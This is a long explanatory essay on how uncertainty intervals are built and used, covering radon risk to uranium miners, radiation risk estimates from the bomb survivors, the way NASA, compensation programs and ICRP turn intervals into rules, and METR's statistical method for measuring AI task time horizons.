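*Low radon exposures and lung cancer risk* (Lane, Tomasek and colleagues, 2019) combined data on Czech, French and Beaverlodge miners with low exposures and found an excess relative risk of 2.2% per WLM. Recent studies of miners in Ontario and France had found lower risks. Lane and colleagues suggest that those studies relied more on poorly estimated early exposures, which would lower their risk estimates.

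### Carrying a risk to another population

All the miners in these studies were men, so analysts have to make an assumption about how radon affects women. If radon multiplies everyone's baseline rate by the same factor, it causes far fewer deaths among women, who have lower rates of lung cancer. If it adds the same number of deaths per 100,000 people, women and men have similar risks. The National Research Council committee chose the first assumption and calculated that the second would raise women's excess lifetime risk about 2.5 times. Most of the difference in baseline rates comes from smoking, so the right choice depends on how smoking and radon interact.

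The same problem is worse for other kinds of radiation, because most estimates come from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan and the United States have very different rates of some cancers. Stomach cancer, for example, is much more common in Japan. To apply the Japanese results to Americans, an analyst can assume that radiation raises the cancer rate by the same percentage in both countries (relative transport) or that it adds the same number of cases in both (absolute transport).

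BEIR VII, a 2006 report from the National Academies, published both calculations for 100,000 American men exposed to 0.1 gray (Gy) of radiation. A gray is a unit of the energy that tissue absorbs, and 0.1 Gy is several times the dose from a typical CT scan. Relative transport gives 25 extra cases of stomach cancer over the men's lifetimes, and absolute transport gives 280. Both estimates use data from the same survivors, and following them for longer would not show which assumption is right for Americans.

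Miners and householders also breathe differently, and the particles that carry radon's decay products differ in size between mines and homes, so one WLM may give the lungs a different dose in a home than in a mine. This difference mattered less. When the National Research Council committee allowed for it and for uncertainty about radon levels in homes, the interval for the share of men's lung cancer deaths caused by radon went from 9–24% to 10–26% in one of its two preferred models.

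### The shape of the response at low doses

Many of the cancers among the bomb survivors followed doses of 0.1 to 4 Gy, received almost instantly. Most people who need protection receive much smaller doses spread over years. To estimate their risk, analysts extend a curve below the dose range where the survivors' data are informative.

For gamma rays and X-rays, radiation biologists often use a curve with two terms:

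risk = aD + bD²

Suppose the risk from a dose of D Gy is aD + bD², and a and b are equal. A dose of 1 Gy then carries a risk of 2a, so a straight line from zero to that point has a slope of 2a. At very small doses the squared term is negligible and the true slope is only a, so the straight line overestimates the risk by a factor of 2. Analysts divide the straight-line estimate by this factor, called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF).

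The evidence on the size of the DDREF conflicts. *Estimating Radiogenic Cancer Risks Addendum* (Puskin, Nelson and Pawel, 1999), an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that the survivors' data on solid tumors suggest a DDREF of about 1, with an upper limit of about 3. Animal experiments usually give 2 to 5. The survivors' data might be consistent with a factor as high as 10 if the Hiroshima bomb released as many neutrons as some physicists then thought.

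With radon, by contrast, a given exposure does more harm when miners receive it slowly, so estimates from heavily exposed miners can understate the risk at low exposure rates. In the pooled data that Kreuzer and colleagues used, the excess relative risk per WLM at the highest exposure rates was 17% of that at the lowest. Risk equations for radon include this effect. Some miners also had exposures not far above those in homes, so estimating the risk in homes requires less extrapolation than estimating low-dose risk from the bomb survivors.

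Analysts still have to extrapolate to the lowest exposures, where there could be a threshold below which radon does no harm. The National Research Council committee found no evidence of such a threshold but could not rule it out. In one of its models, radon in homes accounts for 14.1% of lung cancer deaths among American men if there is no threshold, and 4.8% if the threshold is 148 becquerels per cubic metre.

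A threshold would greatly reduce the estimated harm from radon but somewhat strengthen the case for treating the worst homes. Reducing radon to below 148 becquerels in every home that exceeds that level would prevent 3.7% of lung cancer deaths if there is no threshold. If there is a threshold at 148, it would prevent 4.8%, because the treated homes would then carry no radon risk.

### Smoking and future death rates

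Only six of the 11 cohorts in BEIR VI had data on smoking. In those six, the excess relative risk per WLM was 1.02% for men who had never smoked and 0.48% for men who had. The estimate for men who had never smoked is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.15% to 7.18%, because there were so few of them.

The committee's preferred models double radon's proportional effect for people who have never smoked and reduce it slightly for everyone else. In one of the models, this raises the estimate of radon deaths among never-smokers in the United States from 1,700 to 2,900 a year. The estimated total only falls from 22,300 to 21,800, because most lung cancer deaths occur among smokers. An interval for never-smokers therefore needs to include the uncertainty about this adjustment, even though an interval for the whole population can omit it without much harm.

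Smoking also changes baseline rates over time. A worker who is 18 today will not reach the ages that contribute most to the LEAR for another 50 years, and nobody knows what the lung cancer rate will be then. The usual calculation assumes the rate will stay the same.

Past changes in death rates suggest how large the error could be. When the EPA replaced American death statistics for 1980 with those for 1990, its estimate of lung cancer deaths from radiation rose 38%, from 72 to 99 per 10,000 people per gray. Puskin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rise in the baseline rate. They warn that current rates become less reliable the further ahead one projects, but their interval assumes the 1990 rates and includes no uncertainty about future rates.

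### How the EPA put judgment into its interval

Puskin and colleagues started from the EPA's best estimate for low doses of gamma rays or X-rays to the whole body, which was 5.75 deaths per 100 people per gray. They then listed the ways in which this might be wrong. For each one they chose a probability distribution for the factor by which the estimate should be multiplied to correct it:

risk = 5.75 × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅ × (2 / DDREF)

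The 2 is there because the original estimate already assumed a DDREF of 2. A Monte Carlo simulation produced the interval. The same method produced an interval for lung cancer from a dose to the lungs, where the best estimate was 0.99 deaths per 100 people per gray.

| Source of uncertainty | Distribution for the whole body | Share of variance | Distribution for the lung | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
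| Sampling | Normal, mean 1.0, SD 0.15 | 9% | Normal, mean 1.05, SD 0.29 | 18% |
| Wrong diagnoses | Normal, mean 1.2, SD 0.06 | 1% | Normal, mean 1.3, SD 0.15 | 3% |
| Change in risk over a lifetime | Trapezoid from 0.5 to 1.1 | 14% | Uniform from 0.5 to 1.0 | 8% |
| Transport from Japan to the US | Normal, mean 1.1, SD 0.12 | 5% | Log-uniform from 0.5 to 2 | 33% |
| Errors in the survivors' doses | Normal, mean 0.84, SD 0.095 | 5% | Normal, mean 0.72, SD 0.093 | 3% |
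| DDREF | Uniform from 1 to 2, then a falling tail | 66% | Same | 35% |

The shares of variance are approximate and follow from the distributions. They are shares of the variance in the logarithm of the risk, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add.

The DDREF distribution has half its probability spread evenly between 1 and 2. The other half is above 2 and falls off exponentially, so very large values are possible but unlikely. For transport in the lung, Puskin and colleagues used relative and absolute transport as the two ends of the range. A log-uniform distribution from 0.5 to 2 makes the true risk as likely to be between half the estimate and the estimate as between the estimate and double it. Transport matters much less for the whole body, because absolute transport gives more stomach cancer but less colon and lung cancer, and the errors partly cancel.

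For the whole body, the 90% interval runs from 2.0 to 11 deaths per 100 people per gray. With sampling uncertainty alone, it would run from about 4.3 to 7.2, so an interval like those Sommer and colleagues calculated for radon would leave out about nine tenths of the variance here. For the lung, the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.0, a tenfold range.

Puskin and colleagues call these subjective confidence intervals, because someone had to judge the shape and width of most of the distributions. The 90% is a degree of belief, and nobody has measured how often such intervals contain the true value.

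They also note that the simulation treats sampling error and the change in risk over a lifetime as independent, but both are largest for people exposed as children, who contribute much of the total risk. The interval may therefore be too narrow.

### How BEIR VII did it

The National Academies committee quantified only the three sources of uncertainty it thought most important: sampling, transport and the DDREF. It used the survivors' data and animal experiments to choose a DDREF of 1.5, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 2.3.

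For transport, it took a weighted average of the two calculations on a log scale. For most cancers it gave relative transport a weight of 0.7 and absolute transport 0.3, because it thought the evidence somewhat favored relative transport. It reversed the weights for lung cancer because smoking and radiation seem to add rather than multiply among the bomb survivors. For stomach cancer in men, the calculation is

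25^0.7 × 280^0.3 / 1.5 ≈ 34

The committee then added the variances from the three sources on a log scale and calculated a 95% interval. The table gives the number of extra cancers per 100,000 people exposed to 0.1 Gy.

| Cancer | Relative transport | Absolute transport | Combined estimate | 95% subjective confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach, men | 25 | 280 | 34 | 3 to 350 |
| Liver, men | 23 | 150 | 27 | 4 to 180 |
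| Colon, men | 260 | 180 | 160 | 66 to 360 |
| Lung, men | 250 | 190 | 140 | 50 to 380 |
| Lung, women | 740 | 370 | 300 | 120 to 780 |
| All solid cancers, men | 1,550 | 1,250 | 970 | 490 to 1,920 |

The interval for stomach cancer covers a factor of more than 100, mostly because the two transport assumptions give such different estimates. The interval for all solid cancers covers only a factor of four, because the two assumptions give nearly the same total, though they divide it differently among cancer types, and because the total is based on many more cases.

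### Should an interval include these judgments?

Sommer and colleagues decided against the BEIR VII method because it requires subjective values for the uncertainty in transport and the DDREF. Their intervals for the risk model parameters need no such values, so two analysts with the same inputs will get the same intervals.

Experts can judge the same evidence very differently. The EPA's distribution gives a 37% chance that the DDREF is above 2.3, the top of the BEIR VII range. The survivors' data changed somewhat between the two reports, but much of this difference comes from how the experts weighed the data against animal experiments. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements did a similar analysis in 1997 and got an interval of 1.5 to 8.2 deaths per 100 people per gray, compared with the EPA's 2.0 to 11.

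Puskin and colleagues made an even more important judgment when they gave no probability to a threshold below which radiation carries no risk. They acknowledged that the data could not exclude zero risk at very low doses, but considered the evidence for a threshold too weak to give it any weight. A 90% interval cuts off the lowest 5% of the distribution, so if they had given a 6% probability to there being no risk at environmental doses, the lower end of their interval would have been zero. The upper end is less sensitive to this sort of choice. When reviewers asked for some probability that the DDREF is exactly 1, Puskin and colleagues tried 10% and found that the upper end rose by about 13%.

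The main argument for including the judgments is that leaving out a source of uncertainty gives the same interval as assuming it is zero, which is also a judgment and often a much less plausible one. Few stomach cancer researchers would claim to know exactly how to transport a risk from Japan to the United States. A government official who sees a 95% interval is also likely to think it covers every important source of uncertainty, whatever the methods section says.

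An agency can also make its judgments easy to replace. The EPA published every distribution, so a reader who prefers the BEIR VII range for the DDREF can substitute it and rerun the simulation.

The case for leaving these uncertainties out is stronger for radon than for the bomb survivors. Radon analysts have data on miners with low exposures, so they don't need a DDREF. They can also reduce the transport problem by using baseline rates from a population similar to the miners, as Sommer and colleagues suggest. The choice of equation also made little difference in the pooled data, where Kreuzer and colleagues got a LEAR per WLM of 5.38 in 10,000 from one equation and 5.57 in 10,000 from another. But none of this addresses errors in the exposure records, which probably matter more.

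Comparing cohorts is one way to include some of these errors without asking anyone for a judgment. The excess relative risk in the 11 BEIR VI cohorts ranged from 0.16 per 100 WLM in China to 5.06 at Radium Hill in Australia. Part of this range is due to chance, and the rest must come from real differences between the groups or from errors that differ between them. The National Research Council committee used a method that widens the interval to reflect this disagreement. The method covers errors peculiar to one mining company, which an analysis of Wismut alone cannot detect, but it misses any error that affects all the cohorts in the same way, such as the tendency of random mistakes in exposure records to make radon look safer.

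### How well have earlier intervals held up?

If intervals are wide enough, later and better estimates should usually fall inside them. To compare estimates over time, Kreuzer and colleagues used the same exposure scenario and baseline rates to recalculate the LEAR per WLM for published studies. Their main results come from the Pooled Uranium Miners Analysis (PUMA), a study of seven cohorts.

| Study | Lung cancer deaths | LEAR per WLM (in 10,000) |
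|---|---|---|
| Jacobi, seven cohorts, 1993 | 1,047 | 3.20 |
| BEIR VI, 11 cohorts, 1999 | 2,787 | 5.97 |
| Wismut, followed to 2013 | 3,942 | 2.50 |
| Wismut, followed to 2018 | 4,329 | 3.13 |
| Wismut, joined from 1960, followed to 2013 | 495 | 9.22 |
| Wismut, joined from 1960, followed to 2018 | 663 | 6.10 |
| PUMA | 7,754 | 5.38 or 5.57 |
| PUMA, joined from 1960 | 1,217 | 7.50 or 7.66 |
| PUMA without Wismut | 3,995 | 8.78 |

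The estimate nearly doubled between the Jacobi study and BEIR VI. BEIR VI included more miners, but it also used a different equation. The Jacobi model ignored exposure rate, so it may have underestimated the risk at low exposures. An uncertainty interval for the model's parameters would not have accounted for that omission. In 2010, the ICRP raised its own value from 2.8 to 5 in 10,000 per WLM.

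The apparently close agreement between BEIR VI and PUMA is partly a coincidence. BEIR VI did not include Wismut, which provides half of PUMA's data and has unusually low estimates. Without Wismut, the PUMA estimate is 8.78, almost 50% higher than BEIR VI's.

None of the older values in this table comes with an interval for the lifetime risk, so we cannot check whether such intervals would have been wide enough. The Wismut intervals can be compared with PUMA, although the two sets of results appeared within a year of each other. Dividing the intervals by 94 WLM gives 2.2 to 5.1 in 10,000 per WLM for the best-fitting equation for the full Wismut cohort, and 1.4 to 4.6 for the BEIR VI equation. Both exclude the PUMA estimates, even though half of PUMA's data come from Wismut. The best-fitting equation for men who joined in 1960 or later gives an interval of 3.5 to 13.1, which includes every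 PUMA estimate.

Sommer and colleagues make a similar comparison with more confidence. They note that their intervals for the later men correspond well to the range of published estimates, from 2.50 to 9.22 in 10,000 per WLM, and take this as support for their method. But both ends of that range come from Wismut itself, and five more years of data changed them to 3.13 and 6.10. Without the outdated values, the range is 3.13 to 8.78. The studies also share many miners, so this range is not an independent check on the method.

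Older intervals for the excess relative risk can be hard to use as a test. Grosche, Kreuzer and colleagues (2006), in *Lung cancer risk among German male uranium miners*, estimated the excess relative risk at 0.21% per WLM for the full Wismut cohort, with a 95% interval from 0.18% to 0.24%. The simple linear model for men who joined in 1960 or later gives 1.34%, more than six times as much. The narrow interval may still have been correct, because it described an average over men with very high exposures, often at rates where each WLM does less harm. Applying it to a modern worker would have been a serious mistake.

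The EPA's 1999 analysis is a better test, because its intervals include judgments about most of the sources above and BEIR VII re-estimated the same risks seven years later. Averaged over men and women, BEIR VII's estimates for individual solid cancers add up to about 5.1 deaths per 100 people per gray. Adding leukemia would still leave the total near the middle of the EPA's interval of 2.0 to 11.

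For lung cancer, the BEIR VII average is about 2.05 deaths per 100 people per gray, just above the upper end of the EPA's 90% interval and twice its best estimate. Reducing the DDREF from 2 to 1.5 accounts for a third of that increase. More accurate diagnoses may explain some of the rest, because the BEIR VII committee estimated the risk of each cancer from cancer registries instead of death certificates. Puskin and colleagues had expected wrong diagnoses to bias their lung estimate downward, and had allowed for an error of about 30%.

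The EPA (2015) later adopted most of the BEIR VII models in place of its 1994 ones. The two comparisons are weak evidence of how often such intervals contain the true risk, because both reports relied on the same bomb survivors. Any error in the survivors' records that neither committee noticed would affect both sets of estimates.

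## Which end of the interval do radiation rules act on?

Regulators have to make a yes-or-no decision from an interval, even when nobody has checked its coverage. Suppose the radiation in a job gives one cancer an ERR of 0.3 at every age, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 1.2. If 5% of people die of that cancer anyway, the job adds 1.5 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk, with an interval from about 0.4 to 6. Suppose also that the regulator accepts an added risk of up to 3 percentage points.

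A rule based on the best estimate or the mean allows this job, but a rule based on the upper end of the interval forbids it. The mean passes by a smaller margin than the best estimate. If the distribution is log-normal, its long upper tail raises the mean to 1.9%, above the median of 1.5%. More statistics won't settle which rule is right, because all three use the same distribution. The regulator has to weigh the risk of harming workers against the risk of banning a job that was safe enough.

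### NASA's move from the upper end to the mean

NASA has used both kinds of rule. Its old limit required an astronaut's risk of exposure-induced death (REID), the chance of eventually dying from a cancer caused by spaceflight radiation, to stay below 3% "at a 95 percent confidence level". According to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), the limit applied to the 97.5th percentile of NASA's distribution for the REID, the upper end of a 95% interval. NASA chose such a high percentile partly to allow for other fatal risks, such as heart disease, that its cancer model left out.

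The upper end was about three times the mean, so in practice NASA kept astronauts to a mean REID of 1%. The permitted dose depended on age and sex, because the same dose carries a higher estimated risk for women and for younger people. NASA measures dose in millisieverts (mSv), which adjust the absorbed energy for the damage each type of radiation does and the sensitivity of each organ. The National Academies put the old career limit at 400 mSv for a 55-year-old man and 120 mSv for a 35-year-old woman. The second figure may be wrong, since the same report says the new limit is about three times the old one for a 35-year-old woman, which implies an old limit of about 200 mSv.

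In 2022 NASA replaced these limits with a single career limit of 600 mSv for everyone. This is the dose at which the mean REID of a 35-year-old woman, the most vulnerable case NASA considered, reaches 3%. The new limit allows almost all astronauts more radiation than before, entirely because NASA used the mean instead of the 97.5th percentile. The National Academies point out that if NASA had based the single limit on the same woman but kept the 97.5th percentile, her limit would not have changed and the 55-year-old man's would have fallen.

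A six-month lunar mission shows how much the percentile matters. In 2006 estimates reproduced by the National Academies, a 40-year-old woman would receive about 170 mSv, giving her a risk of 0.82%, with an interval from 0.24% to 3.0%. The mission would use up her lifetime allowance under the old rule, but only 28% of the new one. A 1,000-day Mars mission would break both rules, with a risk of 5.1% and an interval from 1.6% to 16.4%.

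The National Academies supported the change. A single limit gives women and men the same opportunity to fly, and the Canadian, European and Russian agencies also use one, though theirs is 1,000 mSv. The mean is easier to explain than the 97.5th percentile, and it is more stable because it depends less on the poorly known tail of the distribution. But the National Academies also thought accepting a higher risk seemed to conflict with NASA's commitment to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, and asked NASA to publish an ethical justification.

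Cucinotta, Schimmerling and colleagues (2021), in *A Proposed Change to Astronaut Exposures Limits Is a Giant Leap Backwards*, opposed it. Francis Cucinotta had developed the cancer model on which NASA based the 600 mSv. The paper's main objections are:

- The old limits would keep few women from flying this decade. A woman whose first mission was at 35 could spend two years in total on the International Space Station, more than any NASA astronaut had then done.
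- Later versions of the model suggest that the risk at 600 mSv could be much higher than 3%. An upper-end rule gives some protection against such revisions.
- The heavy ions in cosmic rays have much more uncertain effects than the protons from solar storms. A limit in mSv treats equal doses of the two alike, while an upper-end rule would allow less of the more uncertain kind.
- NASA can waive the limit, and would have to for Mars. Cucinotta and colleagues think that a dose limit which the employer can waive is no limit at all, and that only an independent body should grant waivers.

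They describe the 600 mSv as a median estimate, whereas NASA and the National Academies call it a mean. In a skewed distribution like this one, the mean risk is higher than the median, so a limit based on the mean is somewhat stricter.

NASA could have switched to the mean without allowing more radiation. Since the upper end was about three times the mean, a limit of 1% on the mean would have been about as strict as the old rule. The National Academies mentioned this option and recommended that NASA re-examine the 3%. The 3% dates from 1989, when advisers compared spaceflight with jobs such as farming and construction, in which 2% to 5% of workers could expect to die in an accident. Those jobs have since become much safer, so the comparison no longer justifies the figure. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) instead compares the 3% with the cancer risk from smoking, lack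 of exercise and unhealthy diets.

### Paying nuclear workers at the 99th percentile

The United States compensates nuclear weapons workers who develop cancer if radiation at work was "at least as likely as not" the cause. The eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002), part of the online edition of federal regulations, define the probability of causation as the risk from radiation divided by the total risk. In terms of the ERR, that is

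probability of causation = ERR / (1 + ERR)

The result reaches 50% when the ERR is 1, meaning that radiation has doubled the worker's cancer rate. The NIOSH-IREP program calculates it from the worker's age, sex, type of cancer and dose in each year. The calculation includes most of the uncertainties in the EPA's interval, such as the transport of risks from Japan and the DDREF, and adds uncertainty about the worker's own dose. The law requires the Department of Labor to use the 99th percentile of the result.

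Suppose a worker in the invented job develops the cancer. With an ERR of 0.3, the probability of causation is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. But the 99th percentile of the ERR is about 1.56, which gives a probability of causation of 61%, so the worker gets paid. A claim succeeds whenever the distribution gives at least a 1% chance that radiation doubled the cancer rate.

Claimants therefore gain from a wide interval. If scientists knew the ERR exactly, a worker would need a probability of causation of 50% to qualify. If the 95% interval for the ERR extends a factor of 2 on either side of the estimate, a central probability of 31% is enough. The required central probability falls to 16% with a factor of 4, as in the example, and to 6% with a factor of 10. These figures assume a log-normal distribution for the ERR.

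The rules also favor claimants when doctors find a cancer that has spread but cannot tell where it started. The Department of Labor calculates the probability for each likely site and uses the highest.

Weak evidence that radiation causes a particular cancer can also help claimants, though in most settings it would be a reason to leave the disease out. For years the program did not treat chronic lymphocytic leukemia as a cancer that radiation can cause. The US health department changed this (HHS, 2012), and its advisory board agreed that the 99th percentile requirement justified the change "despite the limited evidence of radiogenicity".

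If the best estimate in the example is right, radiation caused about 23 of every 100 such cancers, but the government pays for all 100. A rule based on the best estimate would pay for none of them. Nobody can tell which 23 radiation caused, so any rule that treats these workers alike must either pay for the other 77 or deny the 23. One argument for paying is that the government and its contractors ran the plants and were in a better position than the workers to measure the doses, so a worker should not lose a claim because the employer kept poor records.

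The same argument would not justify using the 99th percentile to set exposure limits. HHS's *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) state that they are not radiation protection standards.

### The ICRP's single number

The dose limits for most radiation workers on Earth don't use an uncertainty interval. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) rely on nominal risk coefficients, which are fixed values for risk per unit of dose. The overall value for fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). The occupational limit is an average of 20 mSv a year, so a worker who received the maximum for 50 years would accumulate 1 sievert and an added fatal cancer risk of about 5%.

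ICRP averages the coefficients over both sexes, all ages and several populations so that countries can use the same values. An inspector can then check compliance by adding up doses, without running a risk model for each worker. The National Academies add that employers on Earth can measure doses fairly well and must also reduce them below the limit where they reasonably can. This should keep most lifetime totals well under 1 sievert.

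Even a rule without an interval involves a choice about how to treat uncertainty. The ICRP's 5% per sievert is close to the EPA's best estimate of 5.75% per gray (for gamma rays, a gray and a sievert are equivalent), but the EPA's interval went up to 11%. If the ICRP had used 11% and still aimed for a risk of 5%, it would have had to cut the lifetime dose to about 0.45 sieverts, or 9 mSv a year. The comparison is rough because the EPA's estimate includes children.

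A single average also hides differences between people. *Radiation detriment calculation methodology*, which summarizes a report from the ICRP's current review of its system, finds that sex, age at exposure, the DDREF and the assumed death rate from each cancer all substantially affect the calculated harm. For radioactive substances that people swallow or inhale, scientists at the UK's Health Protection Agency (HPA) suggest testing whether the average is good enough by comparing the nominal risk with a best estimate for the people actually exposed, taking into account the uncertainty in that estimate.

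The review also found mistakes in the 2007 calculation, including one in the model for breast cancer. According to Ban, who presented the results in an ICRP webinar, correcting them has a limited effect on the overall risk and leaves the 5% unchanged. That coefficient is rounded so heavily that it can stay the same despite a fair amount of error. NASA's standard has a similar tolerance. NASA estimates that reasonable choices of model inputs can easily change the result by 25%, so it need not update the model unless new data change the dose that corresponds to a 3% risk by 30%.

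Stable limits are easier to plan around, but they can hide gradual changes in the evidence. A worker cannot tell from a rounded coefficient or a 30% tolerance how large the risk might be.

### Who pays for ignorance?

Suppose that better dose records narrow the interval in the invented example to 1.0% to 2.25%, while the best estimate stays at 1.5%.

| Rule | Wide interval (0.4% to 6%) | Narrow interval (1.0% to 2.25%) |
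|---|---|---|
| Allow the job if the mean added risk is at most 3% | 1.9%, allowed | 1.5%, allowed |
| Allow the job if the upper end is at most 3% | 6%, forbidden | 2.25%, allowed |
| Pay if the median probability of causation is at least 50% | 23%, no payment | 23%, no payment |
| Pay if its 99th percentile is at least 50% | 61%, payment | 33%, no payment |

Both decisions depend on the upper end of the interval, so with the better records the employer can offer the job and the government no longer has to compensate workers who get the cancer. These rules therefore give the employer and the government a reason to pay for research, although it could raise the estimate. A sick worker with a claim has no such reason, and may have a better chance of compensation if the old records stay lost.

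Under other rules, the people exposed bear the consequences of uncertainty. If a regulator restricts an exposure only when the lower end of the interval is above zero, a small study with a wide interval benefits the employer, who then has little reason to pay for a larger one.

Cucinotta and colleagues defend NASA's old limit partly on the grounds that assessing uncertainty gives an agency a reason to reduce it. Under that limit, when the upper end of the interval was three times the mean, cutting the ratio to 1.5 would have doubled the dose NASA could allow. Under the new rule, the same research would change the allowed dose only if it changed the mean. But NASA has other reasons to want to know the risk, such as planning a Mars mission, and it has continued the research. *NASA Space Cancer Risk Model 2025* (Slaba, Werneth and colleagues, 2026) thoroughly revises the part of the model that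 adjusts for the type of radiation, which is the largest source of uncertainty.

Arguing for a narrower interval is easier than collecting the data to narrow it. If the EPA had counted only sampling uncertainty, the upper end of its interval would have been about 7.2% instead of 11%. If a rule set dose limits from the upper end, an employer who persuaded the regulator to count only sampling uncertainty could expose workers to about 50% more radiation, even though no one had learned anything new about the risk. A rule that names a percentile therefore also needs to specify which uncertainties the interval must include.

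It matters who makes that choice. NASA's own experts set the distributions behind its old limit, so the agency that wanted to fly the missions also determined the interval's width. AI developers that test their own models against their own capability thresholds are in a similar position. The compensation program has more safeguards. Its regulations list the uncertainties in the calculation, and the institute that runs NIOSH-IREP normally has to submit any substantial change to an outside advisory board first. The institute must also announce the change publicly and explain how it affects the probability of causation, so claimants can see whether a new interval will cost them compensation.

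## How are intervals put around measurements of AI capability?

METR's regression for the time horizon is much like the one for the Wismut miners, with successes in place of lung cancer deaths and task length in place of radon exposure. For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. The tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks.

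### Human times

METR usually has several professionals attempt each task, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the typical number as about four. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one slow person than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For the 29% of tasks that had no valid human times, METR used an expert's estimate.

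METR could reasonably have made other choices. Thomas Kwa of METR, who helped write the original time-horizon paper, estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. Counting failed attempts would also lengthen them. The Wismut analysis includes miners who were still alive at the end of follow-up, because the years they survived are evidence about the risk. Similarly, a programmer giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task takes more than ten hours, but METR discards the attempt. Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

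METR's regression then treats each human time as exact, just as the miners' regression treats the recorded exposures as exact.

### The curve and its two parameters

METR assumes that a system's odds of success on a task depend on the task's length t in this way:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the system succeeds half the time. Doubling t divides the odds by 2^β, so success falls off faster when the slope β is larger. A plot of p against the logarithm of t is an S-shaped logistic curve.

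The 80% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds four times out of five, depends on both parameters and equals h / 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With those values, the curve's predicted success rate is 98% on one-minute tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

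METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, which Sommer and colleagues also used for the miners. It chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Sommer and colleagues counted every miner's death equally, but METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

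Nobody has derived the logistic curve from how AI systems solve problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, calls the curve a convenient form and compares it with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of systems and roughly equal horizons. As with the data on miners, several equations may fit adequately.

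### Resampling the tasks

Sommer and colleagues drew their parameters from a normal distribution. METR uses a bootstrap, which creates artificial data sets by resampling the real one:

1. Draw 80 or so families at random from the list, putting each back after drawing it. Some families appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
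3. Within each task drawn, draw from the system's attempts, of which there are typically eight.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

METR repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the horizons as its interval. The method does not rely on a normal approximation, so the interval can be lopsided.

Resampling only the attempts would give an interval that is far too narrow, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent and METR's curve were right, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information about a system's general ability than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

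The Wismut interval shows how much the LEAR might change with another group of miners from the same company. METR's interval shows how much the horizon might change with another set of task families. Its closest equivalent in radiation research is therefore the National Research Council's comparison of 11 mining cohorts, though METR has many more families than the council had cohorts. The bootstrap treats the families as a random sample from a larger population of tasks, but METR's staff chose and built them. It also can't account for kinds of task that no family represents, and Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

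METR runs the bootstrap separately for each system. But if a resampled set happens to contain hard tasks, nearly every system would do worse on it, so the systems share much of the error. Kwa points out that this makes a comparison between two systems somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, he thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

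### Near the top of the task suite

METR's intervals used to extend about a factor of 2 on either side of the estimate, but they became much wider as AI systems began to succeed on most of the tasks. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

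The January 2026 suite increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and METR found that this made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter. But in March, after correcting a mistake in its software, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval that was again wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends entirely on extending the logistic curve beyond the data.

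Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but thought these results showed that the model could do many tasks of that length.

The upper end of the interval is so high because a shallow success curve falls to 50% only at much longer task lengths. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.9, its horizon is 4.7 hours. With a slope of 0.6 it is 10 hours, and with a slope of 0.4 it is 32 hours. It takes failures on long tasks to establish that a slope is steep, and the strongest systems have few of them. If a system succeeded on every task, no finite horizon would fit best.

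The BEIR VI model for recent Wismut miners had a similar problem, because the LEAR depended mostly on ages that few of the men had reached. The missing data will come as those men grow older, whereas METR has to design longer tasks and pay professionals to spend days on them. By the time it finishes, there may be a stronger system to test.

### METR's own checks

In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR tested how much the horizons depend on other choices in the analysis. The table shows some of his results for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the top of the suite.

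| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for every AI system | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

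In the second row, assuming that Opus 4.6 did better on easy tasks shortens its horizon, because the model occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and such unexpected failures strongly affect a maximum likelihood fit. A failure to which the curve gave a probability of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one to which it gave 50%. The fitted curve is therefore shallower and reaches 50% at a greater task length. Removing the easy failures allows a steeper curve that fits the long tasks better.

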